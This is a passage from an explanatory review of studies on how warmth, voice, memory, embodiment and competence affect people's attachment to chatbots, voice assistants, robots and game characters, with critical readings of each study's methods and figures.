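| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.22 (not significant) |

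The measure of separation distress was a single weekly question about whether people felt sad that their conversations for that week were over. The measure of perceived understanding combined three questions about whether people felt connected to the AI, whether it seemed aware of their thoughts and feelings, and whether it really understood them.

The 95% confidence interval for warmth's effect on perceived helpfulness ran from −1.85 to +2.29, so any increase was probably no more than about two points. Human-like conversation can therefore raise attachment without making a system seem more competent. But it also made people feel much better understood, so they may have become attached because they felt heard rather than because the model resembled a person.

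The six-point effect is modest. Average separation distress was between 42 and 50 on a scale where 50 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, so the typical participant was not especially sad. The warm versions were also compared with unusually cold ones, so making an ordinary assistant slightly plainer would probably have a smaller effect.

Attachment peaked at moderate warmth. Separation distress, engagement, seeing the AI as a friend and the wish for future companionship were all highest at a steering strength of 0.5 and lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A model that claims a childhood or gushes over every message may likewise put people off. Garbled text is unlikely to explain the drop at 1, because 297 people in a preliminary study rated the models' writing about equally coherent at every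 strength used in the trials. The median model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already approaching the strength that produced the most attachment.

### The goodbye test

At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could finish immediately or, for the same pay, spend time saying goodbye to their AI. The 44% who chose to say goodbye had an average separation distress score of 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who didn't.

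People may also say goodbye out of politeness, or curiosity about how the AI would respond. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as in the single-session trial, which implies that roughly 28% said it to a model they had just started using. Politeness and curiosity may therefore account for a good part of the 44%. People were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the comparison is only approximate.

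The test gives weaker support for human-like cues than the questionnaires do. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm model but also fairly common with the coldest, so the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant. People who said goodbye to the coldest model were more likely to regret it, with 15.8% feeling more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

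### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to play a game that has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split between liking and wanting in their data. Participants rated the warm models as less engaging over time, by 0.17 points a session, and the cold ones as more engaging, by 0.19 points. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warm ones, while separation distress rose.

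The team then estimated a trend for each person, using their ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was as the measure of liking, and separation distress as the measure of wanting:

- For 45.2%, both rose.
- For 18.1%, both fell.
- For 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell.
- For 23.0%, liking fell while wanting rose. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of developing dependency.

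To express how much the warm models added to the last group, they borrowed a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the unexposed)

The number needed to harm was 23 for warm versions compared with cold ones, a difference of 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm model showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. Most of the people affected in the warm group would therefore probably have shown it with a cold model too. The number needed to harm fell to 11 when the team compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model (roughly 27% affected) and people who debated policy with a cold one (roughly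 18%).

"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. The main analysis counted anyone whose liking trended down and whose sadness trended up, however slightly, and neither trend shows damage to a person's life. The warm models also started with higher ratings, which had more room to drop as the novelty wore off, while the cold models' ratings started low and rose. This alone would lead the analysis to count more users of warm models, even if wanting had risen equally in both groups. The numbers are useful as an early warning, but a company could not use them to predict how many of its customers will become dependent.

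### Topic, memory and wellbeing

The topic of conversation affected some outcomes more than the model's manner did. Discussing emotional topics instead of policy raised reliance by 8.61 points, about three times the effect of a warm manner. The reliance measure covered whether people wished they could consult the AI between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. Emotional topics also raised comfort in sharing personal thoughts by 6.66 points and perceived understanding by 3.52, but people found these conversations 4.34 points less helpful. Because topics were assigned at random, the results are not explained by troubled people choosing to discuss their troubles. Making an assistant plainer may therefore do little to reduce reliance if its developer encourages people to bring it their personal problems.

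Memory had surprisingly little effect. In half of the conversations, the model received summaries of what the person had said before, including facts about them, their preferences and the advice they had received. Participants noticed the difference, rating how well the AI seemed to remember at 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without it, on a scale from 0 to 100. But memory didn't make the AI more likeable, engaging or helpful, and its effects on attachment were mostly null. With memory, people did see the AI as slightly more of a friend (+2.98), and it seemed more conscious to them (+4.53).

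Warmth may have partly substituted for memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm version rated its memory 13.2 points higher than those with a cold version. Four weeks of short, scheduled conversations may also be too little for memory to make much difference. The result doesn't show what happens when a companion someone has used for two years loses its history.

The attachment brought no measurable benefit to wellbeing. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, general wellbeing and social connection before and after the month. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05), and any difference in social health was too small to distinguish from chance. People felt 2.53 points better immediately after talking to a warm model than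 after talking to a cold one, but this difference shrank over the month.

Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, so they may have missed a small benefit rather than suffered harm. These are averages for a general population over one month, and they provide little evidence about people who were already isolated or unwell.

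### Human-like design in ten countries

Kirk and colleagues studied only people in the UK. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues asked what makes a chatbot seem human to people elsewhere. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia and Mexico, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Participants then described in their own words what had or had not made the chat feel like talking to a person.

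They mostly described the conversation. About 32% mentioned how it flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how quickly it replied. These figures include complaints, such as that an instant answer felt mechanical. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, yet when a questionnaire asked the same people about it, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious. Asking about consciousness seems to give people the idea, which is another reason to be wary of surveys that measure anthropomorphism with such questions.

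The percentages are rough, because the AI model that sorted the answers into 38 categories matched the human coders only moderately well, and the coders often disagreed with each other. But the gap between 32% and 0.5% is too wide for sorting errors to explain. Human-like cues and competence also overlap in these answers, since keeping a conversation flowing and understanding someone's point of view both take skill with language. A more capable model will probably seem more human even if nobody gives it a name or a personality.

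In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries used one of four versions of the same chatbot. The researchers varied two groups of features separately:

- Design: the human-like version had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent) and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The plain version had a robot emoji and answered quickly and uniformly.
- Sociability: the sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The plain version kept to facts and tasks.

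Human-like design alone raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.20 on a five-point scale, sociability alone raised them by 0.18, and both together by 0.39. The effects added up, so there is no sign here that a name and a casual style strengthened the effect of sociability. People also sent more messages to the most human-like version than to the plainest one, by a quarter of a standard deviation. That version also wrote more, which may have prolonged the conversations.

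Making the chatbot more human-like did not increase trust. Participants received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Participants sent practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. They also rated the two as equally competent and intelligent, which fits the UK finding that warmth did not change helpfulness.

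Results varied between countries. In Brazil, human-like features made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to think it would make a good friend, and people also reported trusting it more. In Japan, the version with human-like design but no added warmth had the opposite effect on all three. These differences are tentative because only about 100 people used each version in each country, and the analysis produced 108 results (six outcomes in six countries, with three comparisons against the plainest version). About five of those would be statistically significant by chance alone.

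Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who all worked at Google when they did the research, conclude that regulators should avoid blanket restrictions on human-like design. Their evidence supports this for trust in everyday conversation, but not for attachment, which they did not measure. Their closest measure was the question about whether the chatbot would make a good friend, which participants answered after four minutes of conversation on deliberately non-sensitive topics. In the UK trials, the effects of warmth on goodbyes and on the wish for future companionship appeared only after a month of conversations.

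### The same words with a different label

Believing that the other party is a person may be the strongest human-like cue. Researchers can isolate its effect by giving everyone the same text and telling some readers that a human wrote it and others that an AI did.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation and gave each of them a reply. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, confirmed the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 people. All the replies came from an AI, but people found them more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly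 from replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about the person, perhaps because people accept that a machine can understand a problem but doubt that it cares.

One explanation for the penalty is that human sympathy requires some sacrifice. A friend who listens for an hour gives up that hour, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* points out, while a chatbot gives up nothing.

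Not every study finds a clear penalty for the AI label. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate relationship advice written by humans or by GPT-4, in experiments with 641 and 500 participants. In the first experiment, ratings were slightly lower on every measure under the AI label, but none of the differences met the study's strict threshold for significance. The actual source of the advice mattered more than the label. GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality and the human advice 3.58, regardless of label.

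The design may have hidden part of the label's effect. The researchers had picked texts that earlier readers thought especially human. Participants were also judging advice to someone else, and people may care more about who is speaking when the problem is their own. Many participants paid the label little attention. The researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 because they could not correctly recall the information about the author in the instructions. Users of a real product may also overlook a notice that they are talking to an AI.

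*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to testing the label's effect on a bond. Students at German universities spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to questions with a partner, in a procedure designed to make strangers feel close. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, some by people and some by an AI playing fictional students. Participants then showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

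Among the 334 people who discussed deeply personal questions, final closeness averaged 4.17 when their partner was labelled human and 3.72 when it was labelled AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. During the conversation, closeness rose almost as much with the AI label (1.03 points) as with the human label (1.21 points). That difference of 0.18 is less than half of the final 0.45 gap, so the rest must have existed before the personal questions began.

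People also wrote less to a partner they believed to be an AI, about 182 words compared with 198, and those who wrote more felt closer. The AI label may therefore reduce closeness partly by making people engage less in the conversation.

These experiments compare an AI that people think is human with one they know is an AI. A developer can't honestly offer the first, and users of ChatGPT or Replika already know they are talking to an AI. Reminding them should therefore have less effect than the label had on students meeting a stranger. People can also value replies they know come from an AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose each time whether a human or an AI would respond to a painful situation. Participants usually chose the human, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies as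 better and said they felt more heard. Because participants made their own choices, some of that difference may reflect who chose the AI, or when.

### Which cues matter, and how much

A warm, personal conversational style is the best-supported driver of attachment. It raised separation distress in a large, month-long randomised trial, and shorter experiments also found that it makes people feel closer to a chatbot (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*).

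Self-disclosure may be part of what makes people feel close to a conversational AI. When Kleinert and colleagues labelled every partner as human, students felt closer to the AI's characters than to real people after personal conversations (4.48 compared with 3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and students felt closer to partners who used more of these words. But this accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closeness, and the answers came from six AI characters and six people, who differed in other ways too. No study reviewed here has varied self-disclosure while keeping humour, sympathy and agreement the same. For developers, that is the most useful experiment still to run, because an assistant can ask sympathetic questions without inventing a personal history.

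The evidence shows that names and pictures affect how human a system seems, but not that they affect attachment. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) suspect that researchers have been studying the wrong cues. They argue that an assistant starts to feel like someone when it has its own phone number, an entry in the user's contacts and a place in a group chat, however capable the model is. Borges built such an assistant, called Liv, and added it to chats with friends. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby.

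The idea is worth testing, but the evidence for it is limited to one builder's experience and twelve interviews. Liv could also check a calendar, find a scheduling conflict and phone a restaurant to book a table, so we can't conclude from this case that competence was irrelevant.

Human-like conversation explains only part of the attachment in these studies. In the UK trial, separation distress across all versions rose by nearly six points by the fourth week, about as much as the difference between the warm and cold models. The rise was concentrated in the last week, and nobody in the main trial was assigned to have fewer conversations, so it can't be attributed to repeated contact alone. But people can grow sadder about parting from a chatbot even when its developers have made it formal and distant.

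## Voice assistants, robots and game characters

ChatGPT and Replika are both fairly competent, fairly human-like and always available, so it is hard to tell from their users which of these traits drives attachment. Other systems lack one or two of them. A smart speaker has a human voice and stays on all day, but until recently it could barely hold a conversation. A robot dog does no useful work, and most game characters can only deliver lines that a writer has prepared. If people still become attached to one of these systems, the traits it lacks can't be essential to attachment.

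### Adding a voice to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a voice makes people more dependent on a chatbot. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Text users had ordinary ChatGPT. The neutral voice was professional, while the engaging voice was more responsive and expressive in how it sounded and what it said.

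Each person also had one of three kinds of conversation. Some could talk about anything. Others received a new personal topic every day, such as what they were most grateful for. The rest received a new impersonal topic every day, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

The most relevant measure here was a five-point scale of emotional dependence, which covered distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. Among people who spent the same time with the system, voice users were less dependent than text users (β = −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one). They were also slightly less lonely and reported less compulsive use. We would expect the opposite if a human voice increased dependence.

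The differences are small, though. The larger of the two is about 0.15 standard deviations. Average dependence after the first week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.73.

Comparing people at equal usage time also leaves out any effect a voice has by keeping them talking longer. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, and those who spent longer were more dependent (β = 0.10). Fang and colleagues plot use in minutes, so the coefficient may represent 0.10 points of dependence per extra daily minute. If the extra time caused that increase, the engaging voice's 1.81 additional minutes would add about 0.18 points, more than its 0.11-point advantage over text at equal usage time. The neutral voice's extra time would add 0.12 points, against an advantage of 0.07. Users of either voice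 would then be slightly more dependent overall than text users.

That assumption is probably too strong. Daily time wasn't randomly assigned, and people who already felt dependent may have talked for longer because of it. But a company that adds a voice mode can't hold its customers' time constant, so it can't use the adjusted result to predict what will happen.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, notes that the researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one. Both this paper and the main paper adjust for that first score, so their results leave out any difference the voices had already made by then.

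The chatbots also differed in what they said. Fang and colleagues used automated classifiers and found that, on average, 47% of the text chatbot's messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice chatbot and 29% for the neutral one. The text chatbot also validated people's feelings more often. The engaging voice chatbot ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for the text chatbot, perhaps because a spoken reply can cut people off. Text users disclosed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private than speaking, and that readers can imagine whatever voice suits them.

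The trial therefore compared a caring written manner with a less caring spoken one, so it can't isolate the effect of a voice's sound. Its results fit the UK trial of relationship-seeking models, in which warm wording alone raised separation distress.

The kind of voice a chatbot has may matter more than whether it has one. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned voice users a male- or female-sounding voice. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended the month more dependent (β = 0.16) and lonelier (β = 0.17). Random assignment makes this comparison more trustworthy than most of the trial's exploratory findings, but they tested many such relationships, and a few will look significant by chance.

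The results on conversation topics seem to conflict with the UK trial, where people who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI more than those who debated policy. In this study, with daily usage time held equal, people assigned personal topics were lonelier (β = 0.03) but less dependent (β = −0.06) than people who could talk about anything. The different comparison groups explain some of the conflict. People who choose their own topic can talk about whatever is troubling them that day, while a set question about gratitude may feel like a chore. The UK measure of reliance also counted acting on the AI's advice, which people can do without feeling they need the AI emotionally.

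As daily use rose, dependence rose faster among people with impersonal topics than among those who chose their topics freely. Heavy users who wanted explanations and advice could become dependent without confiding in the chatbot.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether a month with the chatbot left people better or worse off than a month without one. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample, but the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

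### Who treats Alexa as a person

Home voice assistants have had names and human voices for years, and they are available at all hours in the kitchen or bedroom. If a voice and constant access were enough to create attachment, it should be common among their users.

People talk about voice assistants as if they were human. Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, cite an earlier analysis of customer reviews, in which some customers called Amazon's Alexa a "bff" or "someone to talk to". They also summarise a study by Purington and colleagues, in which owners were more likely to personify Alexa if they lived with other people or used it sociably. That study counted anyone who wrote "Alexa" or "she" as personifying the device, which is a loose criterion because owners have to say "Alexa" to wake it up.

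The finding about households fits poorly with the theory that people see human qualities in machines because they lack company. But it may just reflect how families talk, since people who share a speaker need a way to refer to it, and "ask her" is easier than "ask the speaker".

Pradhan and colleagues found signs that loneliness matters. They put an Echo Dot, Amazon's small smart speaker, in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 who rarely used technology, and interviewed them every week for three weeks. The same person could see Alexa as human-like at one moment and as an object at another. Alexa seemed more like a person when it responded well or when its owner wanted company. People's views could also change with where the speaker was in the house and how long they had owned it. The study had too few participants to show how common these shifts are.

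In *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface?*, Mascheroni followed 20 families with young children and found that their relationship with a smart speaker depended on the human or machine traits they saw in it and on whether its responses met their expectations. In both studies, how well the speaker conversed affected how human it seemed.

### Friendship over months and years

Talking about Alexa as "she" doesn't make her a friend. Wienrich, Carolus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants on Usage Behavior*, gave smart speakers to students who had never owned one and followed them for nine months. After about three and a half months, 73 students rated how well various roles described the assistant, on a scale from 1 to 7:

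| Role | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Information source | 6.06 |
| Entertainer | 5.54 |
| Assistant | 3.81 |
| Companion | 1.63 |
| Friend | 1.20 |

Since 1 was the lowest possible answer, almost everyone rejected outright the idea that the assistant was a friend. Wienrich and colleagues suspected that people deny such feelings when asked directly, so they also used a questionnaire about the qualities of a close friendship, such as trust and openness, without asking whether the assistant was a friend. The average score was 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers concluded that people see voice assistants as friends far more than they admit or realise.

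That conclusion goes too far. The two numbers come from different scales, and 2.26 is well below the midpoint of 3.5, so the typical student disagreed with the statements. Someone can also trust an assistant to wake them up on time without feeling any friendship for it.

Wienrich and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the students into a group of 40 who saw more friendship in the assistant and a group of 33 who saw less. The first group used the assistant more, enjoyed it more and reported more loneliness. Between late November and mid-February, the first group's average friendship score rose from 2.30 to 2.82, while the other group's hardly changed.

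Part of that rise comes from the method. The researchers grouped people by their February scores, then looked back at their November scores. Anyone who happened to score unusually high in February landed in the friendlier group, so that group would have shown some increase even if nobody's feelings had changed. The average across both groups, a fairer estimate of the growth, rose from about 1.99 to 2.21. Even the friendlier group ended below the midpoint of the scale. Most of the students were women, and all were between 17 and 23, so older or more isolated owners might feel differently.

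*Are Voice Assistants Becoming Family Members?*, a longer study by Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues, also found that few parents saw the assistant as a friend. It surveyed 128 parents every six months for two and a half years. Parents used the assistant more when they enjoyed it and when they would be sad if it were gone, but seeing it as a friend made no significant difference to use. They apparently valued it as a pleasant, useful tool and could expect to miss it for that reason.

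This makes sadness harder to use as a sign of attachment, since a parent might miss a speaker just because it plays songs at bedtime and keeps the shopping list.

In interviews for *Investigating user perceptions of commercial virtual assistants*, nobody said outright that a virtual assistant could be their friend or partner, though one person said they felt "friendly toward it". Another quickly tired of theirs and blamed its robotic voice, which suggests that a poor imitation of a person may be worse than none.

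### Why older speakers made poor companions

Older adults who live alone are the most likely to want company from a smart speaker. Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, gave Echo Dots to 13 of them, with an average age of 76, and interviewed them after eight weeks. Eleven had come to rely on the device in their daily routine, and one said, "I am not going to go without it now." They relied on it mostly for alarms, weather, music, shopping lists and reminders to take medicine.

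Most participants still rejected the voice assistant as a remedy for loneliness. It could handle requests, but it lost track of what they had just said and couldn't keep a conversation going. All 13 had a human-sounding voice available at home at all hours, but it didn't become a companion. The study lasted only eight weeks, and the researchers' weekly check-ins may have given participants some company. But participants blamed the poor conversation, which more time would not have fixed.

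Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, describe similar failures over eight years of research. In one project, they put Google speakers in the homes of 26 pairs, each an older person with mild cognitive impairment and their caregiver. One user told the speaker it was their 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas. It replied, "I don't know how to help with that." Participants still spoke to the device as a being and wanted it to be more like a conversation partner.

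The researchers counted frequent use as success until they looked at the logs. In a smaller project on medicine reminders, about 38% of user interactions came from misunderstandings, as people repeated themselves, rephrased or asked why the reminder had come. High usage could therefore come from users trying to get a simple answer rather than from a growing bond.

### Voice assistants with language models

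Companies are now removing this limitation. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) describes how assistants such as Alexa+ use language models to remember context and follow a conversation, whereas older ones treated each request separately. This improves two possible drivers of attachment, conversational competence and continuity, in a device that already had a voice and was always available.

Zubatiy and colleagues are testing an assistant of this kind, called Robin, with older people who live independently in an assisted living community. It runs on an Echo Dot, has information about each person's hobbies and the community's activities, and starts a conversation twice a day at times the person chooses. The study is at an early stage and has no results on attachment yet. Any such results will be hard to attribute to one cause, because Robin differs from an older smart speaker in how well it talks,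 what it remembers and whether it speaks first.

Amazon is also adjusting the human-like cues. In a July 2025 interview with Fortune, Panos Panay, the executive in charge of Alexa, said "you want a little personality out of your assistant" and that the company was testing the boundaries. Alexa had just told the reporter, in effect, that a fault was the customer's problem. Amazon has since offered several personality styles, which Chain Store Age describes as combinations of five settings: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour.

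Amazon could use these styles to run a much better experiment than any of the home studies so far. It could assign the default style at random and see whether people with an emotionally open Alexa become more attached than people with a reserved one that has the same abilities and is available for the same hours.

The assistant's role may also affect attachment. Shu and colleagues cite research in which people confided more in an AI, and grew more attached to it, when it acted as an adviser rather than a servant. Panay has called the new Alexa a "butler" and "home manager", according to Fortune (2025). "Butler" sounds like a servant, but an assistant that remembers a family's plans and suggests what to do next is closer to an adviser.

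### Robots with and without a job

Robots separate usefulness from human-like cues better than speakers do, because some do no work at all and others work without looking remotely human.

Sony's robot dog AIBO does little except behave like a dog. Shu and colleagues describe nursing-home research in which residents became attached both to an AIBO and to a living dog. The residents gave the robot a lower social status than the dog, but the researchers found no significant difference in how attached they were to each, or in how much each substituted for human company. This shows that a machine with no practical use and no language can inspire affection. The bonds may still have differed in strength, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

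Paro, a furry robot seal, has even fewer abilities. It moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. Tang and colleagues cite research in care institutions where social robots such as Paro had some success in reducing stress and improving mood. This is evidence that the robots can comfort people, but not that people bond with one particular robot, because a cat or another robot seal might have the same effect.

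The Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum, has no face and barely any voice, but it moves around the house by itself. Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) found in *My Roomba Is Rambo* that owners who felt close to their Roomba enjoyed cleaning more and put effort into making it work in their homes. Their affection also helped them tolerate its unreliability. Attachment may therefore lead owners to forgive a robot's failures, which reverses the usual account that competence produces attachment. Researchers who found that attached owners rate their robots as more capable could then wrongly conclude that capability produced the attachment.

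Some of this fondness may come from novelty. For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave Roombas to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months, because people's first reactions to a new gadget are a poor guide to how they will treat it later.

Soldiers use remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots, which were not designed to seem human, to carry cameras into places where a bomb may go off. Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, interviewed 23 US military personnel who worked with them. Many gave their robots names and genders, and some were angry when one was disabled, as PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) reports.

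But team members may be angry at losing a robot because the robot kept them away from explosives, not because they are grieving. Carpenter suggests another explanation in *The Professor of Robot Love*, from the Center for the Study of the Drone, where she compares the feeling to the way players put something of themselves into a game avatar. Operators steer the robot and see through its cameras, so they may be attached to it partly as an extension of themselves. Chatbot users don't have this kind of control, so their bonds may work differently.

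Children can stay fond of a robot they no longer use. In *The robot that stayed*, 12 of the 19 families interviewed about Luka, a retired children's robot, described an emotional bond with it. A nine-year-old called it "kind of like my little brother" and said he would be sad if it were gone, though he knew it was a robot. A mother in another family said it was the closest thing they had to a pet. Luka's usefulness may have helped these bonds form, but it apparently wasn't needed to sustain them.

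| Robot | What it could do | What it looked like | Where people knew it | What researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO | Behave like a dog | A dog | Private homes and nursing homes | Affection, and use as a substitute for company |
| Paro | Respond to touch | A baby seal | Care institutions | Less stress and better mood |
| Roomba | Vacuum floors | A disc | Private homes, for six months in one study | Closeness, more pleasure in cleaning, tolerance of faults |
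| Bomb-disposal robot | Inspect and disable explosives | A machine | Daily military work | Names, genders and anger at its loss |
| Luka | Entertain and engage children | A small character | Family homes, through part of childhood | Talk of a friend, brother or pet |

None of this meets the strict test for attachment described earlier. Shu and colleagues mention owners who scored low on a scale of attachment to products but still longed for their robots, perhaps because a scale written for possessions doesn't measure what people feel for something that behaves like an animal.

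### What a body adds

People can touch a robot, see it turn towards them and come across it in the hall. In the reviews that Tang and colleagues cite, social robots were the most promising of the technologies tested for reducing loneliness. Some older adults saw a robot as a friend or a grandchild, especially when it could hold a two-way conversation.

That ranking doesn't isolate the effect of a body, because a robot seal differs from a speaker in its fur, its movements, its price and people's reasons for using it. To isolate that effect, researchers need to give some people a robot and others a screen, both running the same program with the same voice and memory. Both groups also need the same access. If the robot sits in the living room while the screen version is an app that people have to open, any difference could come from how often people notice each one.

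The study would also have to last for months, because a developer choosing between a cheap app and an expensive robot needs to know whether people still turn to the robot after the novelty wears off.

The conversational results above suggest that a robot's body can make up for a lack of language, but only if people expect little language from it. People don't expect AIBO to hold a conversation, so they aren't disappointed when it can't. The Echo Dot's human voice seems to lead people to expect conversation, which makes its failures more obvious.

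### Game characters

A scripted game character can't answer a question its writers didn't foresee. It can help the player inside the game, for instance by healing them in a fight, but not outside the game. Shu and colleagues treat bonds with fictional characters as a form of parasocial attachment. They distinguish attachment to a character from attachment to the actor, or to the actor in that role.

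Game characters fall between television characters and chatbots, because they react to the player but only within fixed limits. In a typical romance game, the player picks each reply from a short list instead of writing their own. The game tracks these choices and opens new scenes with the character once the player has made enough of the right ones.

A game's story gives a character a past, a goal and a reason to need the player. A chatbot can also claim a life story, but users may find it fake. Players have already accepted that the game is fiction, so when a character talks about her childhood, they don't have to decide whether she is lying.

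Shared history in a game also works differently from a chatbot's memory. In the UK trial, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment. A player and a game character have been through events together, and one may have saved the other. This plausibly matters more than an accurate record of someone's preferences, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

Players also put dozens of hours into the relationship and make choices they may regret. Shu and colleagues cite research in which people who helped create a robot came to see it as an extension of themselves, which made strong attachment easier. A player who designs a companion's appearance or shapes its fate may feel something similar. This differs from attachment to the avatar the player controls, which is closer to what Carpenter describes in robot operators.

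Characters driven by language models also offer open conversation. A player can ask about anything without the character running out of lines, but the character could contradict its own history or forget the scene in which the player saved it. A studio could measure the trade-off by giving all players the same story and letting half of them also talk freely to the character. If both groups miss the character equally when the game ends, story and investment probably account for most of the attachment. If the players who talked freely miss it more, conversation adds to attachment in a way that a good script can't.

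The game character is the weakest of the comparisons on availability. It exists only while someone is playing and never gets in touch first, but a player can reload a favourite scene at any time, so access isn't scarce in the way a friend's time is. An attachment that survives between sessions would therefore be limited evidence that people don't need constant access.

### Whether task competence is necessary

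AIBO and Paro show that a machine can inspire affection or give comfort without doing anything useful. ELIZA made people feel heard even though it had almost no abilities. Some kinds of emotional tie therefore don't require task competence, meaning the ability to answer questions and get things done.

In the longitudinal work that Shu and colleagues cite, by contrast, people had difficulty bonding with robots that had no practical use. The difference may be due to whether people chose the robot. Someone who buys a robot dog already wants one and will enjoy it for what it is, while someone who receives a robot from researchers may wait for it to do something and put it away when it doesn't. Evidence from keen owners therefore understates how much competence would matter to the average customer.

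The competence a system needs also depends on its role. A robot dog has to greet its owner and respond to a pat, and AIBO does that adequately. A conversational companion has to follow what people say, and the older speakers couldn't. So people can bond with a system that does poorly on practical tasks, but probably not with one that fails at what it appears to offer. A chatbot appears to offer conversation, so its developer can't expect a persona and a pleasant voice to make up for a model that loses track of what is being said.

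Task competence isn't enough to make people see a voice assistant as a friend. Tang's participants relied on their speakers for alarms and lists, and Wienrich's students rated theirs highly as sources of information, but hardly any in either group wanted to call the device a companion.

Competence may be enough to make people dependent on a chatbot. In the ChatGPT trial, people who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the month were also more emotionally dependent on it (β = 0.13). Dependence could instead increase trust, because people who depend on a system have a reason to believe it is trustworthy. Fang and colleagues link dependence to heavy practical use, such as seeking advice and help with decisions. They suggest that some people may come to rely on the system's judgement and lose confidence in their own. If competence does lead to dependence, a developer who removes the name, the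 jokes and the claimed feelings could still have customers who feel unable to make decisions without asking the chatbot first.

Alexa's upgrade could be used to test how much conversational ability affects attachment. Many households will keep the same speaker in the same room, with the same name, while the model behind it becomes far better at conversation. Amazon could delay the upgrade for a random set of homes, measure separation distress and comfort-seeking in all homes before and after the first upgrades, and compare the upgraded homes with those still waiting. It would need to keep the personality settings and the number of unprompted messages unchanged until the comparison ended.

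## Task competence and feeling heard

A better model increases a smart speaker's task competence by helping it complete more requests. It may also make the owner feel heard, because it can follow their account of a bad day well enough to give a sensible reply. Most upgrades do both at once, so researchers have to separate the two effects. The simplest method is to keep the model fixed and change only its instructions.

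### Three chatbots on one model

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, used this method in an experiment with 1,381 people. Each person spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, assigned at random. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4:

- The companion, called Jessie, had instructions to be caring and friendly.
- The plain assistant would help with any topic, but in formal, concise language and without responding to emotions.
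- The restricted chatbot could convert units, do basic arithmetic and help with grammar. It declined all other requests.

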